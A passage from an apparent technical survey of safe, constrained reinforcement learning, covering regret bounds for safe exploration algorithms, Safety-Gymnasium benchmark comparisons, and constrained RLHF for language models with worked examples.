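| OptPess-LP | fixed | √T/m + 1/min{m, m²} | 110,000 |
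| DOPE | fixed | √T/m (leading term) | 100,000 |
| DOPE+ | fixed | √T/m + 1/m² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | can change | √T/min{m, m²} | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | can change | √T/m | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | can change | √T/ζ + 1/(mζ) | 11,000 |

If each episode is a single step with a reward between 0 and 1, the regret after a million episodes cannot exceed a million, so the original S-OPS bound is uninformative here. The MA-OPS bound of 11,000 is about a ninth of the lowest of the others, and its search accounts for only 1,000 of that total.

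The advantage looks smaller once the other parameters come back in. For episodes of H steps, with S now counting a state separately at each step where it can occur, the two bounds from the 2026 paper are

S-OPS: H²S√(AT)/m + HS³A/m

MA-OPS: H²S√(AT)/ζ + H²S³A/(mζ)

With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10, m = 1 and ζ = 4, the MA-OPS bound falls below the other bound only after about 16 million episodes. Both are worst-case bounds and may be far above the values either algorithm actually produces. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments.

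#### When a small margin is harmless

The bounds assume that every baseline episode causes the largest possible loss, which greatly overestimates the loss from a baseline that already performs well. Suppose the robot's known policy takes the shortcut on 38% of deliveries and the corridor on the rest. Its average cost is 4.9 and its average reward is 7.52, so its margin is only 0.1, but it loses just 0.08 reward per delivery compared with π_s. To try a candidate with w = 9 once, the robot needs 40 baseline deliveries on average, which lose 3.2 in total. With the detour as its baseline, it would need only one baseline delivery per trial, but that delivery would lose 5.6.

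The reward lost per trial depends on the ratio [R(π_s) − R(baseline)] / m, which is 0.8 for the first baseline and 1.4 for the detour. A larger margin speeds up exploration but does not necessarily reduce the reward lost. MA-OPS helps most when the original baseline has both a small margin and a low reward, as in the problems used to prove the lower bound.

It also doesn't help when the designer already has a "do-nothing" policy. For example, a robot that can stay in its depot at no cost starts with m = ζ = 5, so the search would end by keeping that baseline.

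However, a small m doesn't always mean that the baseline has a high cost, because Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound on that cost. If the detour is the baseline and the designer knows only that it costs at most 4.9, then m is 0.1, although the true margin is 4. Data collected during the search can reveal the true margin, but the search still needs the initial upper bound because every later safety guarantee relies on it.

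### Exploring only where there is a way back

All these methods assume that each episode starts afresh, but a robot that breaks when it falls down a staircase cannot start another. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms assume the agent can reach any state from any other, and so can eventually undo any mistake. They argue that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much.

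They call a policy safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random time, the agent can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This rules out skiing into a valley with no lift, even if the descent itself is harmless.

Two simpler definitions fail when the agent is unsure how its world works. The first requires only that a way back exists in each world the agent considers possible. Suppose the robot goes through a one-way door, and the route home is equally likely to be on the left or the right, with a trap on the other side. A way back exists in both cases, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

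The other would plan with the average of the possible worlds. Suppose a door opens either at every push or never, with equal probability. In the average world, each push has a 50% chance of opening it, so a robot that keeps pushing is almost certain to get out. In reality, it has a 50% chance of staying inside forever.

Deciding whether any policy meets Moldovan and Abbeel's definition is NP-hard, so they substitute a stricter condition that an algorithm can check. It uses the average world but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of returning. The agent solves an ordinary MDP for the best way home from every state, and then a CMDP that rewards exploration and limits the estimated chance of being stranded. The stricter condition also excludes some safe policies, so the agent may explore less than it could.

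#### Certifying one state at a time

In September 2026, Murali, Deka and Baumann published an algorithm that applies the same idea to a limit that must hold at every step (*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*). They argue that guarantees holding only in expectation, or only after learning has finished, are not enough when a single violation can do damage. Their example is a rover on Mars that doesn't know which ground is safe.

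Each place has an unknown safety score, and the rover must stay where the score is at or above a threshold. It starts in a small area known to be safe and takes noisy measurements of the score. The method assumes that the score changes by at most a known amount per metre. For example, if the threshold is 2, the score at one place is at least 3, and the score changes by at most 0.5 per metre, then everywhere within 2 metres of that place is safe.

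The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, adds a certified place to its map only if the rover can step there from the certified area and return through certified ground. It first explores the edges of the area where it is least certain, then plans for reward inside the area. With high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state.

Moldovan and Abbeel warn that safety is generally a property of policies, not states, because the same action in the same state can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Murali and colleagues can define safety for individual states because they assume that each action takes their rover to a state known in advance. If a wheel slipped at random, that assumption would be false and the safety guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also fails if the safety score changes faster than the designer assumed, for example at the edge of a cliff.

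#### A fairer benchmark

An agent with these restrictions may never match the best safe policy, however long it learns. Suppose a rover earns 2 per step on the rim of a crater and could earn 6 per step on the crater floor, which is safe but has no way back up. An agent that knew this would go down, but one that must always keep a way back stays on the rim and earns 4 less per step than π_s.

The fairer benchmark for such an agent is the best policy it could reach while obeying its own rules at every stage. Here that policy stays on the rim. Regret against this benchmark measures how well the agent learned, and the gap between the benchmark and π_s measures how much reward the agent loses by following the rules. A designer should look at both, because an agent can have no regret against the reachable benchmark and still collect very little reward.

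The problem doesn't arise for S-OPS or MA-OPS. When the limit is on expected cost and leaves a positive margin, the agent can try any action as long as it does so rarely enough, so no state is permanently forbidden and π_s is a fair benchmark. As a result, though, some episodes contain the dangerous behaviour that the rover's rules forbid.

### Handing control to a prior policy

A mixture decides before the episode whether to explore. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, called SOOPER, decides again at every step. It relies on a cautious prior policy, which a designer might train in a simulator or from recorded data. The agent follows its own exploratory policy as long as

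cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost < b

where the remaining cost assumes that the agent takes its next proposed action and then follows the prior to the end. Otherwise the prior takes over. With discounting, each part counts for less the later it falls.

Suppose the robot has a cost limit of 5 and has incurred a cost of 2. If taking the next action and then following the prior would add at most 2.5, the total would be at most 4.5, so the robot takes the action. If the estimate is 3.2, the total could reach 5.2, so the robot follows the prior instead. It can still stay within the limit because it confirmed at the previous check that the prior could finish within it.

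The agent improves its exploratory policy in a learned simulation of its environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover wherever it can do better than the prior. Ending runs this way turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, with no Lagrange multiplier to adjust. A bonus for visiting poorly understood states encourages the agent to explore and to enlarge the set of policies it can prove safe.

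*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* criticises methods that expand the safe set before pursuing reward, because they can perform arbitrarily poorly while expanding it. Its algorithm, SOOPER, does both at once. The paper proves that, with high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the limit, and that regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N. Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the environment's dynamics, and it grows with N. Ignoring logarithms, the bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), so it is informative only for fairly smooth dynamics.

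#### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems cover continuous states and actions, which the finite methods above do not. They require smooth dynamics, rewards and costs with known constants, normally distributed noise, and a learned model whose error bars contain the true dynamics. The prior must also be safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible. The practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, with no guarantee that this disagreement is as large as the true error.

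The regret theorem also assumes that the safe optimum's cost is strictly below the limit. Taken literally, this excludes the problems where the limit matters most, because a safe optimum in the trade-off range has a cost equal to the limit. The paper allows the optimum's cost to be arbitrarily close to the limit, so the theorem can be read more generously as comparing SOOPER with a policy whose cost is slightly below the limit and whose reward is almost as high as the optimum's.

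A harder problem is that the handover rule applies to each run separately, much like the limit that Ho and colleagues apply after every history. At the earlier junction, with the limit raised slightly to 4.1, always taking the risky route is strictly safe and earns 5 on average. But if choosing that route commits the robot to its full cost of 8, the rule hands control to the prior every time. If the prior takes the careful route, the robot earns 1 on average, even after it has learned every cost exactly.

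According to the paper's proof sketch, handovers become rarer as the model improves because the optimal policy is safe. At the junction they don't become rarer, because the optimal policy is safe only on average. The regret guarantee therefore seems to need an optimal safe policy that passes the check in nearly every run. If the optimal policy fails the check more often than that, the fair benchmark for SOOPER, as for the rover, is the best policy its own rule allows.

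SOOPER also depends on being able to reset the system. The paper leaves the problem of learning in a single run without resets to future work, so a designer whose robot cannot recover from a fall still has to make sure that the robot avoids states it cannot get out of.

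## Measured gaps in control benchmarks and language-model fine-tuning

Measuring the gaps between the three policies in a trained system requires one learner that maximises reward, one that minimises cost and one that respects the cost limit. Recent papers mostly compare constrained learners with each other, so readers have to infer the gaps from those comparisons, and some of the inferred gaps have an impossible sign.

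### The Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Many of these papers use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that Ji and co-authors published in 2023. In its velocity tasks, a legged robot earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small penalty for the torque it applies. The robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step where it exceeds a speed threshold. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the usual cost limit of 25 allows speeding on 2.5% of the steps in a full-length episode.

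In the navigation tasks, a small wheeled robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push an object into place. It earns a little reward for progress and a lot for finishing, and it incurs cost when it touches a hazard or a moving obstacle hits it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses a cost limit of 10 for these tasks.

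### Six learners on two velocity tasks

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) compares six constrained learners with a cost limit of 25. SACLag and TD3Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to the standard algorithms SAC and TD3. SACPID and TD3PID adjust the multiplier according to the size, history and trend of the violation. WCSAC and the paper's own method, SL-SAC, control the average cost of the worst runs (CVaR) instead of the expected cost.

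| Learner | Ant reward | Ant cost | Ant unspent limit | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah cost | Half-cheetah unspent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACLag | 1,707 ± 136 | 13.7 ± 5.8 | 11.3 | 2,777 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 9.3 | 17.8 |
| TD3Lag | 1,613 ± 444 | 23.9 ± 4.9 | 1.1 | 2,707 ± 77 | 13.8 ± 14.7 | 11.2 |
| SACPID | 1,823 ± 82 | 4.6 ± 1.9 | 20.4 | 2,646 ± 94 | 12.4 ± 1.6 | 12.6 |
| TD3PID | 2,948 ± 535 | 40.5 ± 9.6 | −15.5 | 2,739 ± 141 | 44.6 ± 0.9 | −19.6 |
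| WCSAC | 2,846 ± 13 | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 14.4 | 2,814 ± 22 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| SL-SAC | 3,104 ± 20 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 21.4 | 2,828 ± 14 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The training curves for these tasks average five runs with different random seeds. The unused part of the limit is 25 minus the measured cost.

The table has no unconstrained learner, so the nearest stand-in for π_r is TD3PID, which exceeds the limit by 15.5 on the ant task and 19.6 on the half-cheetah task. Subtracting the reward of SL-SAC, the best safe learner, from TD3PID's gives an apparent shortfall of −157 for the ant and −89 for the half-cheetah, but a true shortfall cannot be negative.

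Suppose training leaves the safe learner e_s short of π_s, and the unconstrained learner e_r short of π_r. Then

measured shortfall = true shortfall + e_s − e_r

The measured figure can therefore be too high or too low, even when the comparison includes a proper unconstrained learner. It also varies by chance. TD3PID's spread on the ant task is more than three times the apparent shortfall, so another five runs could turn the shortfall into a surplus.

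A policy can also use most of its cost limit and still earn less reward than one that uses little of it. On the ant task, TD3Lag uses almost all of its limit and earns about half as much reward as SL-SAC, which uses less than 4 of its 25 units.

#### What the unspent limit is worth

SL-SAC leaves part of its cost limit unused, partly by design, because controlling the worst runs is stricter than controlling the average. Doing so gives up little reward. The ant's speed threshold is about 2.62, and its reward for moving equals its forward speed. Ignoring torque, an unconstrained ant that could run at twice the threshold throughout would earn about 2,622 more than an ant running exactly at the threshold, and its cost would be 1,000. A mixture that ran this fast in 2.5% of episodes would use the whole limit of 25 and gain only about 66. The remaining shortfall of about 2,557 comes from the speed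 threshold, so setting the limit at 25 instead of 0 makes little difference.

The reward formula also limits how much reward SL-SAC could be losing to poor training. The ant earns 1 per step for staying upright, so an ant that never exceeds the speed limit can earn at most 3,622 in an episode. SL-SAC earns about 520 less, partly because of torque penalties.

In a CMDP, lowering the cost further has no value once the policy is safe. SL-SAC's higher reward is therefore a better argument for it than having the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks, which Keswani and colleagues count as a success.

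#### Bounds on the margin

None of these comparisons includes a learner trained only to minimise cost, so they don't measure the feasibility margin directly. But costs are never negative, so the margin is at most b, and any policy with a measured cost C implies a margin of at least b − C. Two learners have zero measured cost on the half-cheetah task, so the margin there is 25. On the ant task, SL-SAC's cost implies a margin between 21.4 and 25. An ant that stands still would never exceed the speed limit, so the margin should again be 25.

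This reasoning is less helpful in a navigation task with moving obstacles, which can hit a robot that stays still. An experimenter would have to train a cost minimiser to learn how much of the cost is avoidable.

### Whether spending more of the limit earns more

Fan and colleagues tested their boundary-seeking algorithm on one navigation task, SafetyPointGoal1. Each update has two parts. The first follows the reward gradient after removing the component along the cost gradient, so a small step raises reward without changing cost. The second is the push described earlier, which moves the policy towards the cost limit in proportion to its distance from that limit.

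They compared it with CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost, and ESPO, which adjusts its updates to how the reward and cost gradients interact. Their algorithm earned the most reward and kept its cost closest to the limit, while the costs of both baselines settled well below it. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the scores, the limit, the number of seeds or the spread in its text.

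The result fits the theorem that a safe optimum in the trade-off range reaches the cost limit. It doesn't show that the extra cost produced the extra reward, because a better optimiser could have earned more reward at any cost level. A fairer test would raise the baselines' nominal limit until their actual cost matched, then compare rewards. Fan and colleagues caution that one task does not establish a general ranking.

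One measure of success is the absolute difference between a policy's cost and the cost limit. With a limit of 25, costs of 23 and 27 score equally well, although only the first is safe. The signed difference would distinguish costs below the limit from costs above it.

### Cost that accumulates during training

Comparing final policies leaves out the total cost a learner accumulates during training. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) aims mainly to reduce this total. A learner that stayed exactly at a cost limit of 10 per 1,000-step episode would accumulate a cost of 100,000 over 10 million steps.

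SHAPO changes the updates of an existing constrained algorithm:

1. It computes the usual gradient g of the training objective with respect to the policy's parameters.
2. It finds a nearby policy that performs worse, by moving the parameters against g.
3. It computes the gradient again at that worse policy.
4. It uses the second gradient to update the original policy.

The move in step 2 is

ε = −√(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) × F⁻¹g

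where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ limits how far the worse policy may differ from the original.

Mani and colleagues calculate the effect for a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution. With δ = 0.005, the gradient for an action three standard deviations from the mean is about 30% larger if the action turned out worse than average, and about 24% smaller if it turned out better. The learner therefore reacts more strongly to rare bad outcomes than to rare good ones. With δ = 0.0001, the setting that most often worked best, both changes are only about 4%. "Worse than average" refers to reward minus λ times cost, so a harmless action with a poor reward is treated the same way as a dangerous one.

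The experiments used two navigation tasks with a limit of 10, and two tasks in which an ant or a two-legged walker must run without falling. The learners trained for 10 million steps on the first pair and 5 million on the second, with five seeds. On each task, Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to existing constrained algorithms and found that it improved safety, reward or both. The paper plots averages and standard errors but doesn't tabulate them, so it is hard to give exact figures for the gains. The comparison somewhat favours SHAPO, because they tuned its two extra settings but kept the original algorithms' settings fixed.

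Falling is an unusual cost because it ends the episode and prevents further reward, so staying upright also helps an ant maximise reward. Mani and colleagues confirmed this link by adding SHAPO to an algorithm with no cost constraint. The ant and the walker had fewer episodes end early and learned faster, while the half-cheetah, whose episodes don't end in a fall, benefited little. In such tasks, much of the cost during training may come from inexperience, and the true reward shortfall may be small.

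### Exploration with a limited step

An off-policy learner reuses stored experience, so it needs less new data. The policy that collects the data can differ from the one to be deployed, so there are two costs to report, one for each policy. Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to control both.

COX-Q explores by shifting the learned policy's average action. When the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts the action towards a higher optimistic estimate of reward. When the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q combines the reward and cost gradients and removes any part that would lower reward or raise cost. It then limits the size of the shift. For example, if the predicted cost is 2 below the limit and each unit of shift adds 0.5 to it, COX-Q shifts by at most 4 units. It also reduces the largest permitted shift when recent cost has been too high.

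These rules depend on accurate cost predictions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that poor predictions early in training leave the cost of data collection uncontrolled. Unlike the baseline methods in the previous section, COX-Q therefore offers no guarantee for every episode.

The COX-Q experiments used ten seeds on four velocity tasks and five navigation tasks, with results reported as curves. On the velocity tasks, COX-Q kept the cost during data collection near or below the limit, while the policies intended for deployment quickly reached almost zero cost. It is unclear how far below the limit those policies were, because the main text gives the limit as 5 and the appendix gives it as 25.

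In one velocity task, none of the baselines learned to make the humanoid robot walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold, so their costs were near zero. Judged by cost alone, they would rank as excellent, and their failure could be mistaken for safety.

On the navigation tasks, the new exploration rule made little difference. Reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps. The learner's initial cost estimates were too low, which led to violations. Li and colleagues conclude that learning rare costs accurately was the bigger problem.

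They also made each simulation step 2.5 times longer and shortened episodes to 400 steps. Their limit of 10 therefore allows cost on 2.5% of steps, the same share as a limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode. Mani and colleagues mention no such change, so their limit of 10 may be considerably stricter.

#### A driving test that no learner passed

Li and colleagues give full results for SMARTS, a driving simulator where a car earns reward for progress and for reaching its goal. Each learner trained once and then drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. Below, an episode counts as unsafe if it ended in a collision, a drive off the road or a serious traffic violation. CPPOPID, SACLag, CAL and ORAC are earlier constrained methods, but ORAC was modified to learn costs the same way as COX-Q.

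| Learner | Overtaking: unsafe | Overtaking: out of time | Intersection: unsafe | T-junction: unsafe | Unsafe events in training, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 21.5% | 0% | 10.7% | 14.5% | 14,179 |
| SACLag | 9.8% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 5,290 |
| CAL | 9.7% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 5.0% | 44.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 5.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4,582 |

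ORAC and COX-Q are almost equally safe when overtaking, but ORAC runs out of time in 44% of episodes. Their costs are nearly the same and their rewards must be far apart, so most of ORAC's caution there does not make it safer. COX-Q has the lowest unsafe rates in the other two scenarios, although CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training in all three. At the intersection, COX-Q had 14 unsafe episodes and ORAC had 19. Chance could explain that difference even before accounting for variation between training runs.

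Each unsafe event has a cost of 10 and the limit is 0.01, so a safe policy can have at most about one such event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q's best result is seven in 1,000. Li and colleagues chose this limit to make the learners reduce cost as far as they could, so the results are better evidence about the cost minimiser than about π_s, and they don't establish that any policy can meet the limit. Other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling, so some collisions may be unavoidable and the margin could be negative.

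### A more informative experiment

A researcher could measure all three distances by training the same network with the same algorithm on reward alone, on cost alone, and with several different limits. In theory, the best safe reward must rise with the limit, and ever less steeply. If measured rewards fall as the limit rises, or the curve bends upwards by more than chance allows, training or the network has failed to reach the safe optimum. As a second check, π_s must earn at least as much reward as the best mixture of two trained policies that stays within the limit.

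The result also depends on when training stops. According to *SGPC*, estimates of future reward may be unreliable just after a policy becomes safe, because the learner trained them mostly on unsafe behaviour. This can add to the oscillation that a changing multiplier causes. An average over the last stretch of training, reported together with the share of evaluations that broke the limit, would therefore be more informative than a single final score.

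### Language models with a helpfulness reward and a harm cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applies the constrained approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's comparisons of its responses. Each prompt is a state and the whole response is one action, so an episode has a single decision.

Dai and co-authors asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. They also trained the cost model on labels marking individual responses as safe or unsafe, so that unsafe responses should score above zero and safe ones below it. They then maximised average reward subject to a limit on average cost, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

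After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from about 53% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to about 2.5%. Judges also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. This comparison shows that safety and helpfulness can improve together, but measuring the reward shortfall would require a second model trained in the same way for helpfulness alone.

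Later work has addressed the limits of this method. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang et al., 2025) analyses how much is lost because a language model cannot represent every possible policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu et al., 2025) aims below the cost limit by training against a deliberately pessimistic version of it, then tests whether the finished model meets the real limit.

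#### The three policies with a penalty for drift

RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is often the model before this training. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of their probability under the new model divided by their probability under the reference. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy has a closed form:

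π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β )

where x is the prompt and y the response. As before, raising λ from 0 moves the solution from π_r towards π_c, which here is the cost minimiser with the highest J. The safe optimum π_s uses the smallest λ that brings the average cost down to the limit.

Suppose the reference model has three possible responses to a prompt. A refusal has reward 0 and cost 0, a careful answer has reward 2 and cost 0, and a harmful answer has reward 3 and cost 1. Let β be 1, and let the limit on average cost be 0.1.

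| Policy | Refusal | Careful | Harmful | Reward | Cost | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| π_c | 18% | 82% | 0% | 1.63 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| π_s | 17% | 73% | 10% | 1.77 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| π_r | 7% | 33% | 60% | 2.45 | 0.60 | 1.91 |

The three policies are in the same order as before, with J in place of reward. The multiplier λ for π_s is about 2.6. Like the entropy bonus described earlier, the KL penalty gives each λ exactly one best policy, so fixing the penalty per unit of harm at this value recovers π_s.

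Helpfulness alone need not follow that order. Suppose a good response has reward 1 and cost 0, a bad one has reward 0 and cost 1, and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 1, π_r gives the good response 73% of the time. Limiting expected cost to 0.1 raises this to 90%, so the constrained model is more helpful. Its J is still lower, because it moves further from the reference model. A negative shortfall in measured helpfulness is therefore possible even with perfect training.

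#### When the cost model is wrong

The reward and cost in this setting are learned scores. Suppose the cost model in the three-response example gives a quarter of the harmful answers a cost of 0. These missed answers make up only 5% of the reference model's responses, so the cost model looks 95% accurate.

The constrained optimum still has an estimated cost of 0.10, but its true cost is about 0.34. Harmful answers that the cost model misses now make up 24% of responses, compared with 15% under π_r. The constraint removes the harmful answers that the cost model detects, and some of their probability moves to the ones it misses. Doubling β reduces the missed answers to about 13%, because the language model stays closer to the reference, but it also makes the language model less helpful.

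More prompts and a pessimistic limit protect against sampling error, but they don't reveal harmful responses that the cost model consistently scores as harmless. Finding those requires checking the final model's responses with human reviewers or another independent test, because training has changed which responses are common.

Costs written by hand can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues gave their simulated car a smaller cost for leaving the road than for a collision. The car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other cars, so they went back to the same cost for both.

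#### When harm is concentrated on a few prompts

A limit on average cost lets safe responses to some prompts offset harmful responses to others. Signed scores make this easier because safe responses can have negative costs. If responses to 90% of prompts have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 9, the average is 0, so the model meets a limit of zero while responding harmfully to one prompt in ten.

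The harm is also likely to be concentrated in certain prompts. The same multiplier applies to every prompt, so the optimal policy allows harm where it adds the most reward per unit of cost. If annotators judge helpfulness without considering harm, those may be the prompts that ask for something dangerous.

The average harm rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 8% of dangerous requests and never to ordinary ones. Its average harm rate is 4% in training if half the prompts are dangerous, and 0.08% in use if 1% of users' prompts are, although it is just as likely to respond harmfully to a dangerous request.

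In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng and co-authors penalise violations on each prompt, so a very safe response to one prompt cannot offset a harmful response to another. This stricter condition cannot reduce the shortfall and may increase it. Checking the condition also takes more data, because an evaluator needs several responses to each prompt.

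Repeated sampling shows whether harmful responses are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few, which an average harm rate cannot show. A rate of 2.5% could mean that every prompt has a 2.5% chance of a harmful response, or that one prompt in 40 always gets one. With 20 responses to each prompt, about 40% of prompts would have at least one harmful response in the first case. In the second, only 2.5% of prompts would, but all 20 of their responses would be harmful.
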